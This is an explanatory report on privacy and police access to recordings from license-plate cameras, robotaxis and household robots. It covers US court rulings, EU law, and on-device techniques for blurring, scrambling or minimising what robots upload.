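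The strongest evidence in favour of the cameras is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers. They compared 216 agencies that had activated fixed readers with others that had not. They explain in City Journal that car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison group in the year after activation. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the drop.

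Clearances for car theft also rose by about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras were active, so some of it must have had another cause. Nationally, police cleared only 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16 percent increase would bring that to about 9.5 percent. The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen cars that owners got back, although recovered cars typically came back about six hours sooner.

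Woodburn's figures show why a study needs a comparison group. The town reported 581 felonies from March to October, down from 693 in the same months a year earlier. Felonies had already dropped from 105 to 79 in April, when the town had only one camera. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) concludes from many tests of plate readers that their effect depends heavily on how a department uses them.

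None of these studies isolates the benefit of national sharing. Mourtgos and Adams measured what happened after an agency turned on its own cameras, and the agency might keep much of that benefit if it shared data only with its neighbours. Distant cameras sometimes help. After a driver killed a pedestrian in Woodburn and fled, a plate reader in Idaho recorded the car, and police eventually found it in Minnesota. But an officer could have asked the Idaho police to search for that car without having permanent access to their records.

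### Cities that left

By October 2025, Austin, Syracuse, Berkeley and other places had cancelled or suspended their Flock contracts. The council in Redmond, Washington, voted unanimously to switch off its cameras after learning that Border Patrol had accessed the system in nearby Auburn, according to a report quoted by Techdirt. The Los Angeles police dropped their Flock contract in July 2026, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026).

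Cities and agencies dropped Flock's cameras at a faster rate in the summer of 2026. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) cites an activist group's count of more than 50 agencies or places that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras between January and mid-August. *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) cites another campaign group's count of 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone.

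Even 214 is only about 4 percent of the communities where Flock operates. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some cities replaced Flock with a competitor, and that privacy experts said the alternatives were no better. A city that leaves Flock protects people on its own streets, but its residents are still recorded when they drive through a town that uses it.

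### When one company owns all the cameras

Each town that joined the network made what looked like a small decision, about a few cameras on its own roads. The risk grew with the number of agencies on the other side. If each outside agency has a chance $q$ of making at least one search in a year that the town would object to, and there are $n$ such agencies acting independently, the chance of at least one objectionable search is

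$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose $q$, the chance that any one agency misuses the data, is one in 1,000. If the town shares with 20 neighbouring departments, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is about 2 percent. With the 4,733 outside agencies that searched Woodburn's network, the chance is more than 99 percent.

A robotaxi company would not need any town's agreement to open its recordings from every city at once. But the same central control could make the data easier to protect. The company could refuse all outside searches with a single rule and keep one log of its employees' searches, without relying on each local police agency to choose the right sharing settings.

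Some private companies in Flock's network already share data from many cities. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that police in Yakima had access to the cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some in other states. The towns around those stores did not have to approve this. A delivery company could give police the same kind of access to its robots' cameras.

The vehicles could also read plates without special plate readers. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) explores how vision-language models can identify a vehicle's plate, make and model in citizens' ordinary video. A fleet operator could therefore update the software on existing cars to read plates, at least on nearby vehicles, and check them against a police hot list as the cars drive. There is no public evidence that any robotaxi company does this for the police.

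Outsiders would also find it much harder to discover misuse of a private fleet's data. The public learned about the searches of Danville's, Renton's and Ball State University's cameras because public records laws apply to police departments and public universities. Those laws generally don't cover a private company's internal search logs. Woodburn's cameras were turned off three days after a council meeting about them, but a council has no contract with a robotaxi company to cancel.

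## When can police obtain what a robot or vehicle recorded?

American police have obtained video from robotaxis and at least one delivery robot. Most of the publicly known cases are fairly ordinary, involving an attempted theft, a burglary or a hit-and-run. Courts have not yet ruled on more troubling requests, such as one for pictures of everyone a fleet filmed outside a clinic.

### What the known cases show

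In February 2023, two men in Hollywood tried to steal a Serve Robotics robot that delivered food for Uber Eats. Police arrested the men, and a court convicted them. Emails described in 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* show that the robot's remote driver emailed a video clip to an officer in March, and that Serve uploaded footage in July in response to a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

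Serve was the victim of this crime, so it had good reason to help. A detective on the case said that police could not have identified the men without the video, and the department said it knew of no similar incidents. Nothing in this case suggests that police were using delivery robots to watch a neighbourhood. But Serve's privacy policy allowed it to share information whenever it thought this necessary to protect people's safety or its own property, and Serve didn't explain how long it kept video. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, wondered whether the company would refuse if police asked for footage of a particular area.

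A Waymo robotaxi was nearby when a human driver struck a pedestrian in a Los Angeles hit-and-run. In 2025 the police posted the robotaxi's video on YouTube and asked the public to help identify the driver. Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool of Law Enforcement* reports that the police had obtained a warrant. The published clip carried the words "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

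The Marshall Project's *More Police Are Using Your Cameras for Video Evidence* reports that Bloomberg News had earlier found ten cases in which police served search warrants on robotaxi operators. Criminal Legal News reports at least nine by July 2023, in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona. Both figures are minimums because they include only the warrants that journalists found. In one case, San Francisco investigators watching doorbell video of a hit-and-run noticed a Waymo car nearby, which led them to seek the car's footage.

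During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalized Waymo cars, apparently because they thought police could use the video. There is no evidence that police did so, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* mentions earlier protest investigations in which police used robotaxi footage, always with a warrant or subpoena, but it names no case. NPR's account is safer to rely on until someone identifies one.

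### When the video had gone or never came

In January 2026, a burglar stole athletic wear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a waiting Waymo. By the time police filed a warrant in April for the account details and video, Waymo no longer had the cabin footage. It had exterior footage, but the faces were blurred. The account details didn't help, and nearly six months after the burglary, police had still not made an arrest, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026).

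These dates give a rough idea of how long Waymo keeps video, which its privacy policy doesn't state. The cabin footage lasted less than four months, while the exterior footage still existed at least two months later. One case doesn't establish a rule, because Waymo may treat some trips differently. The blurring protects bystanders only if Waymo doesn't also keep a clear original, since a court could order the company to produce it.

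Police around Phoenix have had trouble getting video even when a Waymo was in the crash. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police there between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In several of them, officers repeatedly asked for video and never received it. After a 2023 crash in Chandler, a passenger gave police a photograph of the fleeing car's license plate, but the case still went inactive.

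Waymo told Focal News that it generally requires a warrant or court order. The officers may have sent only informal requests, in which case Waymo was applying its usual policy. Two outside experts suspected, without presenting evidence, that Waymo wanted to avoid liability, for example by hiding cases in which its cars brake for something that isn't there.

Waymo does sometimes volunteer information. After a motorcyclist died in a Tempe crash involving a Waymo and a hit-and-run driver, the company said it had given police the fleeing car's license plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. A death is a much stronger reason to help than a dented bumper, but the contrast shows how much disclosure depends on the company's judgment.

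### Waymo's policy and the missing numbers

Waymo's stated policy is to "challenge, limit, or reject" police requests that have no valid legal basis or are too broad. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has publicly defended the policy, Gizmodo reports. It probably protects people on the street better than the law alone does, since police may not need a warrant for a short clip of a public road. But Waymo could change it, and Ring restored police requests little more than a year after withdrawing them.

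Waymo doesn't disclose how often it shares footage, so outsiders can't easily tell how it applies the policy. Its sister company Google reports that governments worldwide made nearly 290,000 requests for user information in the first half of 2025, and that it disclosed some information in more than 80 percent of cases. NPR notes that these figures cover all of Google's platforms, including Waymo. Even 1,000 requests for robotaxi video would be only about a third of one percent of the total, so readers can't use the total to estimate how often police asked Waymo for video.

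### Four ways to get a recording

Police in the United States can get a company's recording in four main ways:

| Method | Who decides | What police need |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge or magistrate | Probable cause, and a specific description of what they want |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor, grand jury or court | Relevance to a case, which is much easier to show |
| Voluntary disclosure | The company | Nothing, if no law or contract forbids it |
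| Emergency disclosure | The company | A believable account of urgent danger |

Probable cause means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A company that thinks a subpoena or warrant is too broad can ask a court to narrow or cancel it, though police often carry out a warrant before anyone else outside the court has seen it.

The rules also depend on whose recording it is. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally bars companies that store customers' files from volunteering the contents to police. It makes exceptions for consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Ring relied on the emergency exception when it gave police video from customers' cameras in 2022. The Act probably doesn't cover street video that a robotaxi company records for its own use, so the company could email that video to a detective, much as Serve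 did.

When a company stores the recordings, police can also get them from the company without the camera owner's consent. In a case described by The Marshall Project, police served a warrant on Ring for footage from more than 20 cameras belonging to Michael Larkin, an Ohio homeowner. Ring told him that it had to comply even if he didn't want to share the video. The same could happen to the owner of a household robot that uploads its recordings to its maker.

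### When the company calls the police

On 6 July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, stopped a Waymo with two 15-year-olds inside. Police said Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, and that the company then disabled the car and called them. The car stayed in a parking lot until officers arrived. The teenagers were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from the car. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reports that the guns fired water beads.

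The police department posted on Facebook, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" A spokesperson, Jeanine Luna, told NPR that officers made a high-risk traffic stop because the call had described a "firearm" and possibly intoxicated passengers. They released the teenagers to their parents, and any charges would depend on the video from inside the car. Waymo did not respond to NPR, so it is unclear whether software or an employee first noticed the behaviour, and whether anyone checked the video before calling.

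In the San Francisco burglary, detectives started with a known crime and had to satisfy a judge before Waymo searched one trip. By contrast, a company that reports crimes as they happen has to monitor passengers who have done nothing wrong and decide for itself what to report. A short retention period wouldn't prevent such reporting, because it doesn't require stored footage.

There are good arguments for some monitoring. Bruce Schneier compares it to a taxi driver glancing in the mirror, and notes that Waymo has to know who slashed the seats. A human driver would also call the police if passengers appeared to be firing a gun at the street. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, says that carriers such as Waymo already have a duty to report or protect under some laws. Reporting can also help people outside the car. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent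 in Michigan called 911, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The main objection is that a passenger can't see who is watching or know what will trigger a call. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, said that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Acquisti doubted that passengers are told clearly how a company will use the data, and worried that companies might use a duty to report as an excuse to collect identifiable data about everybody.

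A false gun alert can be dangerous because the officers who approach the car have been told to expect a firearm. Suppose a company runs a million rides a week, ten of which involve a real weapon, and its software detects nine of them. If the software also wrongly flags one ride in 10,000, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only nine of its 109 alerts are real. An employee who watches the video can discard most of the false alarms, but may mistake a realistic toy for a gun.

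### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. It generally doesn't restrict a company that calls the police on its own initiative, although it can apply if the police direct the company to search on their behalf. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a "search" for evidence of a crime, so most disputes about stored data begin with whether obtaining it was a search.

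Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally treated police conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. In the 1970s the Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in deposit slips, and a telephone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialled, because each had voluntarily given the information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In 1983 the Court held in *United States v. Knotts* that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in those movements.

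These older rulings were hard to apply to phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of which cell sites a suspect's phone connected to. The records located the suspect an average of about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed a person's movements as a whole and people don't share such records voluntarily in any meaningful sense.

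*Carpenter* left open whether the same reasoning applied to cameras that film only public places. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and neighbouring states, considered planes that photographed Baltimore for the police. The planes covered about 90 percent of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and the images were kept for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but police could follow a dot from a crime scene and combine its track with other information to identify the person. The court ruled eight to seven that looking through this data was a search. The decision is the closest precedent for a fleet, because everything the planes photographed was outdoors.

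### The geofence case

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie*. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

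In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining Google's Location History data was a search. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected this, partly because a single visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. More importantly, police who can pick any two hours from a record of everyone's movements have access to what the opinion calls "a virtual panopticon".

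The majority also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. Google had repeatedly prompted people to switch on Location History without telling them in the prompt how often it would record their location. The majority compared the data to emails or photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them.

The ruling left open whether the police had acted lawfully. The case went back to the Fourth Circuit, which has to consider whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each stage. Even if it wasn't, courts may still admit the evidence if officers obtained it in good faith. The trial judge had already admitted it on that basis, despite finding that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. Police can still act without a warrant in a real emergency.

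Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further and found the second and third stages unlawful. She noted that police first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Companies can therefore protect people by contesting broad requests, even when police have a warrant, but 16 or so strangers near a robbery shouldn't have to depend on a company to object.

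### Plate readers after *Chatrie*

Lower courts disagree about how far this reasoning extends to cameras on public roads. In the best-known dispute, two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. On 27 January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*, a federal judge ruled for the city, which then had 176 of the cameras. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) records that the federal government supported Norfolk. The judge found that the cameras did not capture all of people's movements, as Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) explains. But the judge warned that such cameras could violate people's rights in the future, according to WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026).

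Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) in April. The Policing Project, a research centre, supports them, arguing that the system's reach makes using it a search. In ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), civil liberties groups stress that the cameras record people who are not suspected of a crime and feed the data into interconnected databases. The court also has the rest of *Chatrie* before it, and can follow or distinguish its own Baltimore decision.

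*Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes how two other federal judges reached opposite conclusions in the autumn. In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a search by a deputy who had apparently looked up a car only because it had a California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. Hill warned that plate readers could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city".

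In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found this unpersuasive and refused to exclude similar evidence. He said that a plate reader provides only a snapshot of a car on a public road, and that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system might become. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) makes much the same argument, describing the company's records as separate observations at fixed places. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling. *Chicago appeals court to weigh in* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Chicago was also preparing to consider Illinois's plate readers in September.

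### Would this reasoning protect people on the street?

The Constitution probably doesn't require police to get a warrant for a robotaxi's video of one crash, because the crash happened in public and the short clip reveals little about anyone's life. The case for a warrant is stronger when police want to track one person through weeks of a fleet's recordings or identify everyone who visited a particular building.

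How complete would such a record be? At the rough rate estimated earlier, Waymo's cars pass a spot on an average street in its San Francisco and Los Angeles areas about 40 times a day. Somebody who spends two hours a day outdoors would then be passed

$$40 \times \frac{2}{24} \approx 3 \text{ times a day.}$$

That is far fewer than the 101 daily locations in *Carpenter* or the 720 in *Chatrie*. With five times as many cars on the same streets, the number would be about 17. But each sighting contains much more than a phone's position, since it may show what the person was carrying and who else was there.

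Three sightings a day is more than in Hill's case, which involved only about fifty in a month, or fewer than two a day. If higher courts adopt Hill's reasoning, today's robotaxi fleets could already record enough to count as the whole of a person's movements, provided that someone could link the sightings to that person. If they adopt Lewis's, even a much larger fleet might provide only a series of snapshots. The outcome depends mainly on whether judges look at how much police actually learn about one person or how much the system allows them to look up about anyone.

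*Chatrie* partly supports the broader view, because a searchable video collection, like Google's data, would let police choose a place after the event and see who had been there. But the Court also relied on the fact that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and it distinguished *Knotts* partly because that case involved only public roads. This reasoning undermines the broader view because a robotaxi is also confined to public roads. The Baltimore ruling helps fill this gap, but it binds courts in only five states and was decided by a single vote.

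The third-party doctrine applies poorly to bystanders because someone walking past a delivery robot gives its operator nothing, unlike a bank customer who chooses to hand over a deposit slip. Police would have a stronger argument that the bystander was in plain view. Passengers have a weaker privacy claim than bystanders because they chose the ride and accepted the company's terms. Only 5 percent of Americans had ridden in a driverless car by July 2026, according to a poll cited by NPR, so a court might not consider the service as unavoidable as a phone. In *Chatrie*, though, the majority refused to make privacy depend on how many people use a particular feature.

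Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would replace the privacy test with one based on the amendment's text, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Under that test, Chatrie could argue that a record of his movements was one of his papers. A bystander would find it much harder to argue that a robotaxi company's video was one of theirs.

Delivery drones can also film over fences. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to look into a fenced back garden from a plane flying at 1,000 feet. The officers viewed the garden with the naked eye on a single flight. A company whose drones film the same gardens every day would have a far more revealing record, and the Baltimore decision suggests that some judges would treat it differently.

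Even a favourable ruling would help relatively few of the people in the recordings. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, but someone whose picture a detective looked at and ignored will usually never find out, and has no trial at which to object.

### A robot inside the home

The constitutional argument for protection is much stronger inside a home. The Supreme Court has held that police conduct a search when they use a thermal imager to detect heat from a house, or a beeper to find out whether an object is inside one. In *Chatrie*, the majority repeated an earlier example in which an officer conducts a search by opening a front door slightly, even though the officer sees only a rug. By the same logic, a robot vacuum's floor plan or a log of when it steered around someone would probably deserve protection, as well as its video.

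Storing the recordings with the maker shouldn't remove that protection. If owners can open a robot's video in an app and regard it as theirs, it closely resembles the photographs and emails discussed in *Chatrie*. Protection is less certain for Tau's customers, who agree that a company may film their homes and keep the video to train its models. Police could argue that these customers knowingly handed the recordings over. A court would probably still hesitate to let police view the inside of someone's apartment without a warrant, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question.

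Prosecutors have already sought recordings from home devices. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes the case of James Bates, an Arkansas man charged with murder after a friend died in his hot tub. Prosecutors asked Amazon for recordings from Bates's Echo smart speaker. Amazon resisted until Bates agreed to release them, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. The case suggests that a recording made at home can sometimes help the person who lives there.

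A warrant requirement does not stop members of a household from using a robot to record each other. In a case from Taiwan that Fradella and colleagues also describe, a man who suspected his wife of an affair opened the app for their robot vacuum and saw her with another man on its live camera feed. He recorded the video and used it to win about $16,000 in damages from the two of them. A court then sentenced him to five months in jail for recording private activity without consent and fined him about $4,700.

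Police also don't need a warrant if the owner agrees to hand over a recording. In practice, whoever controls the robot's account makes that choice. A nanny filmed in her employer's kitchen would have no chance to refuse, even if the police were investigating her.

### The European Union

European law applies earlier, when a company makes the recording. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, video in which someone could recognize a person is personal data. The company must have a lawful reason to collect it, inform people, and keep it only as long as necessary. These rules also protect people in plain view on public streets.

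The regulation exempts people who record for purely personal or household purposes, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2014, in *Ryneš*, that the exemption did not cover a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. A family that uses a robot only indoors is probably exempt, but the robot's maker is not exempt if it receives the recordings.

A separate EU directive governs how police handle personal data and allows them to use it only when necessary. National law determines how they obtain a recording from a company, so police in Germany may need a different kind of order than police in Spain.

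The EU's AI Act adds limits on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance from physical features such as their face or gait by comparing them with a database. Police may not do this in real time in public places, except to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
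- find suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, national law must permit it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Police in the EU therefore couldn't ordinarily connect a robotaxi fleet to a list of wanted faces and wait for an alert. The Act is less strict about searching stored video. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, police will generally need approval within 48 hours for such a search and will have to connect it to a particular crime or missing person.

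These limits on biometric identification would not cover many of the searches described earlier, because number plates and clothes are not biometric features. Police who looked for the man outside the clinic by his green coat would still have to follow data protection law, but they would avoid the AI Act's ban as long as the software did not also compare his face or the way he walks.

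## How much does processing data on the device protect people?

A company can hand over, leak or misuse only the recordings it holds or can fetch from its machines. On-device processing means running the AI on the machine so that raw recordings don't have to leave it. If robotaxis and doorbells worked this way, police would have far less to request from Waymo or Ring. But most machines still send some data, so the protection depends on what they send and who can change that later.

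### From raw video to nothing

| What leaves the machine | What the operator can learn | What a court could order the operator to produce | What an intruder on its servers could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Nearly everything the cameras saw | Any clip it still has | The whole archive |
| Blurred video | Places, times, clothes and any face the software missed | Blurred clips, and any surviving originals | The same clips |
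| Embeddings, maps or descriptions | What appeared where and when | Search results, without pictures to check them | A small index that is easy to steal |
| Alerts only | Events on a list the developer chose | The log of alerts | The log of alerts |
| Nothing | Who owns the machine | Customer records | Customer records |

The amount of data falls steeply from one row to the next. One camera on a robotaxi from the earlier example records 18 GB a day, an index of that video takes up 37 MB, and a hundred short alerts would fit in 20 KB. The privacy risk doesn't fall as fast, because one alert that someone fell in the bathroom at 3 a.m. can reveal more than an hour of video from an empty hallway does.

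None of these designs gives much protection against an intruder who takes over the machine itself, and police with a warrant for a robot can read whatever is in its memory.

### What can run on board

Robotaxis already use onboard computers to drive, because waiting for a distant server would delay braking. Lisondra and colleagues find that hospital and household robots often can't rely on remote servers either, because of delays, unstable connections and privacy concerns. But a robot's own chips have tight limits on computing power and energy.

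Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model, released in March 2025, ran mostly in the cloud, with a small component on the robot, so camera images had to leave the building. In June 2025 the company released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on a two-armed robot. Developers could teach the on-device model a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations, although Google DeepMind still rated the cloud version as more capable.

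The American company Figure also put its whole Helix system inside its humanoid in 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller model corrects the robot's movements 200 times a second. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs about 14 GB of memory. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in August 2025, has 128 GB.

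Speed alone is a weak reason to process data on the robot. Physical Intelligence, another robot developer, reported that its π0 model took 73 milliseconds to plan a series of movements on a high-end gaming graphics card. Sending the images to a similar card over a local wireless network added only 13 milliseconds. A maker whose robots have a good connection may therefore prefer to run the model on a separate computer, which makes the robot cheaper and extends its battery life.

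Running the model locally doesn't stop the robot from uploading its recordings afterwards. A manufacturer that wants training data can do both, so a customer who reads "runs on the device" still has to find out what the device uploads.

### Blurring faces and plates

The simplest way to make video less revealing is to find the faces and number plates in each frame and cover them before upload. This works only if the software finds them nearly every time. Suppose it detects a face in 99 percent of frames, and a pedestrian is in view for 15 seconds at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 150 frames shows the face clearly is

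$$1-0.99^{150}\approx 78\%.$$

In practice, software that overlooks a face in one frame will often overlook it in the next. That exposes fewer people, but for longer.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) presents PCVS, a method that conceals objects the user specifies in live video and calculates the probability that they stay hidden. The researchers demonstrated it on a ground robot, an indoor service robot and a drone. PCVS preserved privacy in 97 percent of cases on average across videos of different lengths.

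The user in those demonstrations asked for a probability above 80 percent that nothing private would show, and one run had a guarantee of 81 percent for the whole operation. Most blurring software offers less, but this still allows up to a 19 percent chance that something private will show at some point. Meeting even that guarantee for a 150-frame video requires the software to succeed in about 99.86 percent of frames, if errors are independent.

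Blurring can also leave enough information to recover what it hides. It usually averages neighbouring pixels, so an attacker who knows the method can blur every possible character and see which one matches. If the attacker can test the characters separately, a seven-character plate takes at most $7 \times 36 = 252$ comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation* (2025) lists inaccurate blurring and AI-based reconstruction among the weaknesses of existing methods. A solid black box is safer because it contains nothing to reconstruct, but it would still leave the man outside the clinic searchable by his green coat.

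### Pictures that only a detector can use

Some robots lack the computing power to run a good object detector and have to send their images to a cloud service. Ordinary encryption protects the images in transit, but the service has to decrypt them to process them. *Privacy–Preserving Robotic Perception for Object Detection in Curious Cloud Robotics* (Antonazzi, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a small neural network on the robot to scramble each image before the robot sends it. To a person, the result looks close to noise, but an ordinary cloud detector can still find people in it.

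The natural way to train such a network is to minimize

$$\lambda L_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{privacy}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is high when the detector makes mistakes, $L_{\text{privacy}}$ is high when the image reveals too much, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The difficulty is that nobody has a good formula for $L_{\text{privacy}}$. Rewarding the network for changing as many pixels as possible won't do, because a photographic negative differs from the original almost everywhere and anyone can still read it.

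Earlier researchers had left out the privacy term and compressed the image through a narrow bottleneck, leaving room only for what the task required. That worked for a system that puts one label on a whole picture, but it fails for a detector that has to find people anywhere in the frame. When Antonazzi and colleagues compressed each image into 256 numbers, the detection score fell from 87 to 24 out of 100. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that a wider bottleneck helps both the detector and the attacker.

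A detector proposes thousands of overlapping boxes that might contain an object, then discards most of them. A scrambler that has to preserve all of these boxes ends up preserving most of the picture. Antonazzi and colleagues therefore trained their scrambler on only a few boxes per person. Some fit the person well, and the others are background areas that the detector mistakenly scored highly, which the scrambler should suppress.

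They then trained an attacker, a second network that tries to rebuild the original images from the scrambled ones. Antonazzi (2025), in *The Challenge of Domain Shift in Real-World Robotic Vision*, a doctoral thesis, reports these results for about 250 images that a service robot took in a university building:

| Images sent to the detector | Detection score | People found under a strict test | Similarity of rebuilt image to original |
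|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 95% | 100 |
| Scrambled, trained on all boxes | 87 | 86% | 81 |
| Scrambled, 4 good and 4 bad boxes | 85 | 80% | 61 |
| Scrambled, 2 good and 2 bad boxes | 83 | 67% | 54 |
| Scrambled, 1 good and 1 bad box | 68 | 58% | 53 |

The detection score understates how much worse the detector performs. With two boxes of each kind, the score drops by only 13 points, but the detector misses a third of the people under the strict test, which counts only confident and well-placed detections. That miss rate might be acceptable for counting visitors, but a robot that relied on the detector to avoid hitting people would need another sensor, such as lidar.

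The privacy result is harder to interpret. A more sophisticated attacker, trained to recover edges and fine detail, did no better on standard test images, which is encouraging. But it is unclear from a similarity score of 54 whether a colleague would recognize the person in the rebuilt picture. The attacker also worked on one image at a time, while a real cloud service could combine many frames of the same person. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026), which obscures images that robots use to work out where they are, doesn't score privacy, on the grounds that no single measure suits every user and use.

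Even perfect scrambling would hide only what people look like. The cloud service would still receive data showing when someone is at home and where in the room they are standing. De Coninck, Wang and colleagues have built a similar scrambler for cameras that detect pedestrians, and it has the same limitation.

Antonazzi's robot had an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a chip from 2017, which could scramble five images a second but run the detector on only one image a second. A robot with newer hardware that can run the detector at full speed doesn't need to send its images elsewhere for detection.

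### Cameras that never form a picture

Blurring and scrambling both start with an ordinary image in the robot's memory, where an intruder could find it. Taras and colleagues, robotics researchers in Australia, want to eliminate that image. The University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) presents their approach as protection from robot vacuums, baby monitors and delivery drones.

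In their design, circuits process the electronic signals from the sensor before converting them to digital values, according to an interview published by the telecoms company Orange. Someone who later breaks into the device would find only the altered data. The researchers tested the idea in simulation by replacing normal camera images with altered ones, and the robots could still do their usual tasks. They hoped to add object recognition later, so the design is much further from a product than blurring is.

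A lens can do part of the work too. *Deep Optical Coding Design in Computational Imaging* (2022) describes a freeform lens that degrades the picture but lets software read the position of a person's body. Its designers adjust the shape of the lens to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{pose}} - \text{MSE}(\text{degraded image}, \text{original image}).$$

The first term is the error in the body pose, and the second, the mean squared error, measures how much the two images differ. As with the photographic negative, a large difference doesn't guarantee that the person is unrecognizable.

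The main advantage of such hardware is that its protection lasts. A new owner of the company can't use a software update to restore detail that the lens never let through. Because the limit is permanent, it is unattractive for a general household robot, which may have to read a medicine label or find a lost earring. Such hardware suits machines with one narrow job, such as vacuums and fall detectors.

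### Maps and descriptions reveal more than they seem to

A robot can also process its images locally and send only the results. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) tested how much such results reveal. The study trained attackers on 80 of 120 simulated household scenes and tested them on 20 unseen ones.

For navigation, the robot sent one of three maps. The first showed the free floor space with exact measurements. The second kept the shape of that space but removed the scale and absolute position, and the third kept only a network of connected points. A planner navigated equally well with all three. An attacker was then given a copy of a map with about 30 percent of its features dropped and noise added to its numbers. The attacker still matched the copy to the right scene 97 percent of the time for the map with exact measurements, 53 percent for the map without scale,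 and 78 percent for the network. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

The network of points revealed more than the map without scale, even though it contained less detail. In another set of 120 simulated houses, the map without scale revealed more. A developer therefore can't assume that the least detailed map is the most private, and has to test the maps against an attack.

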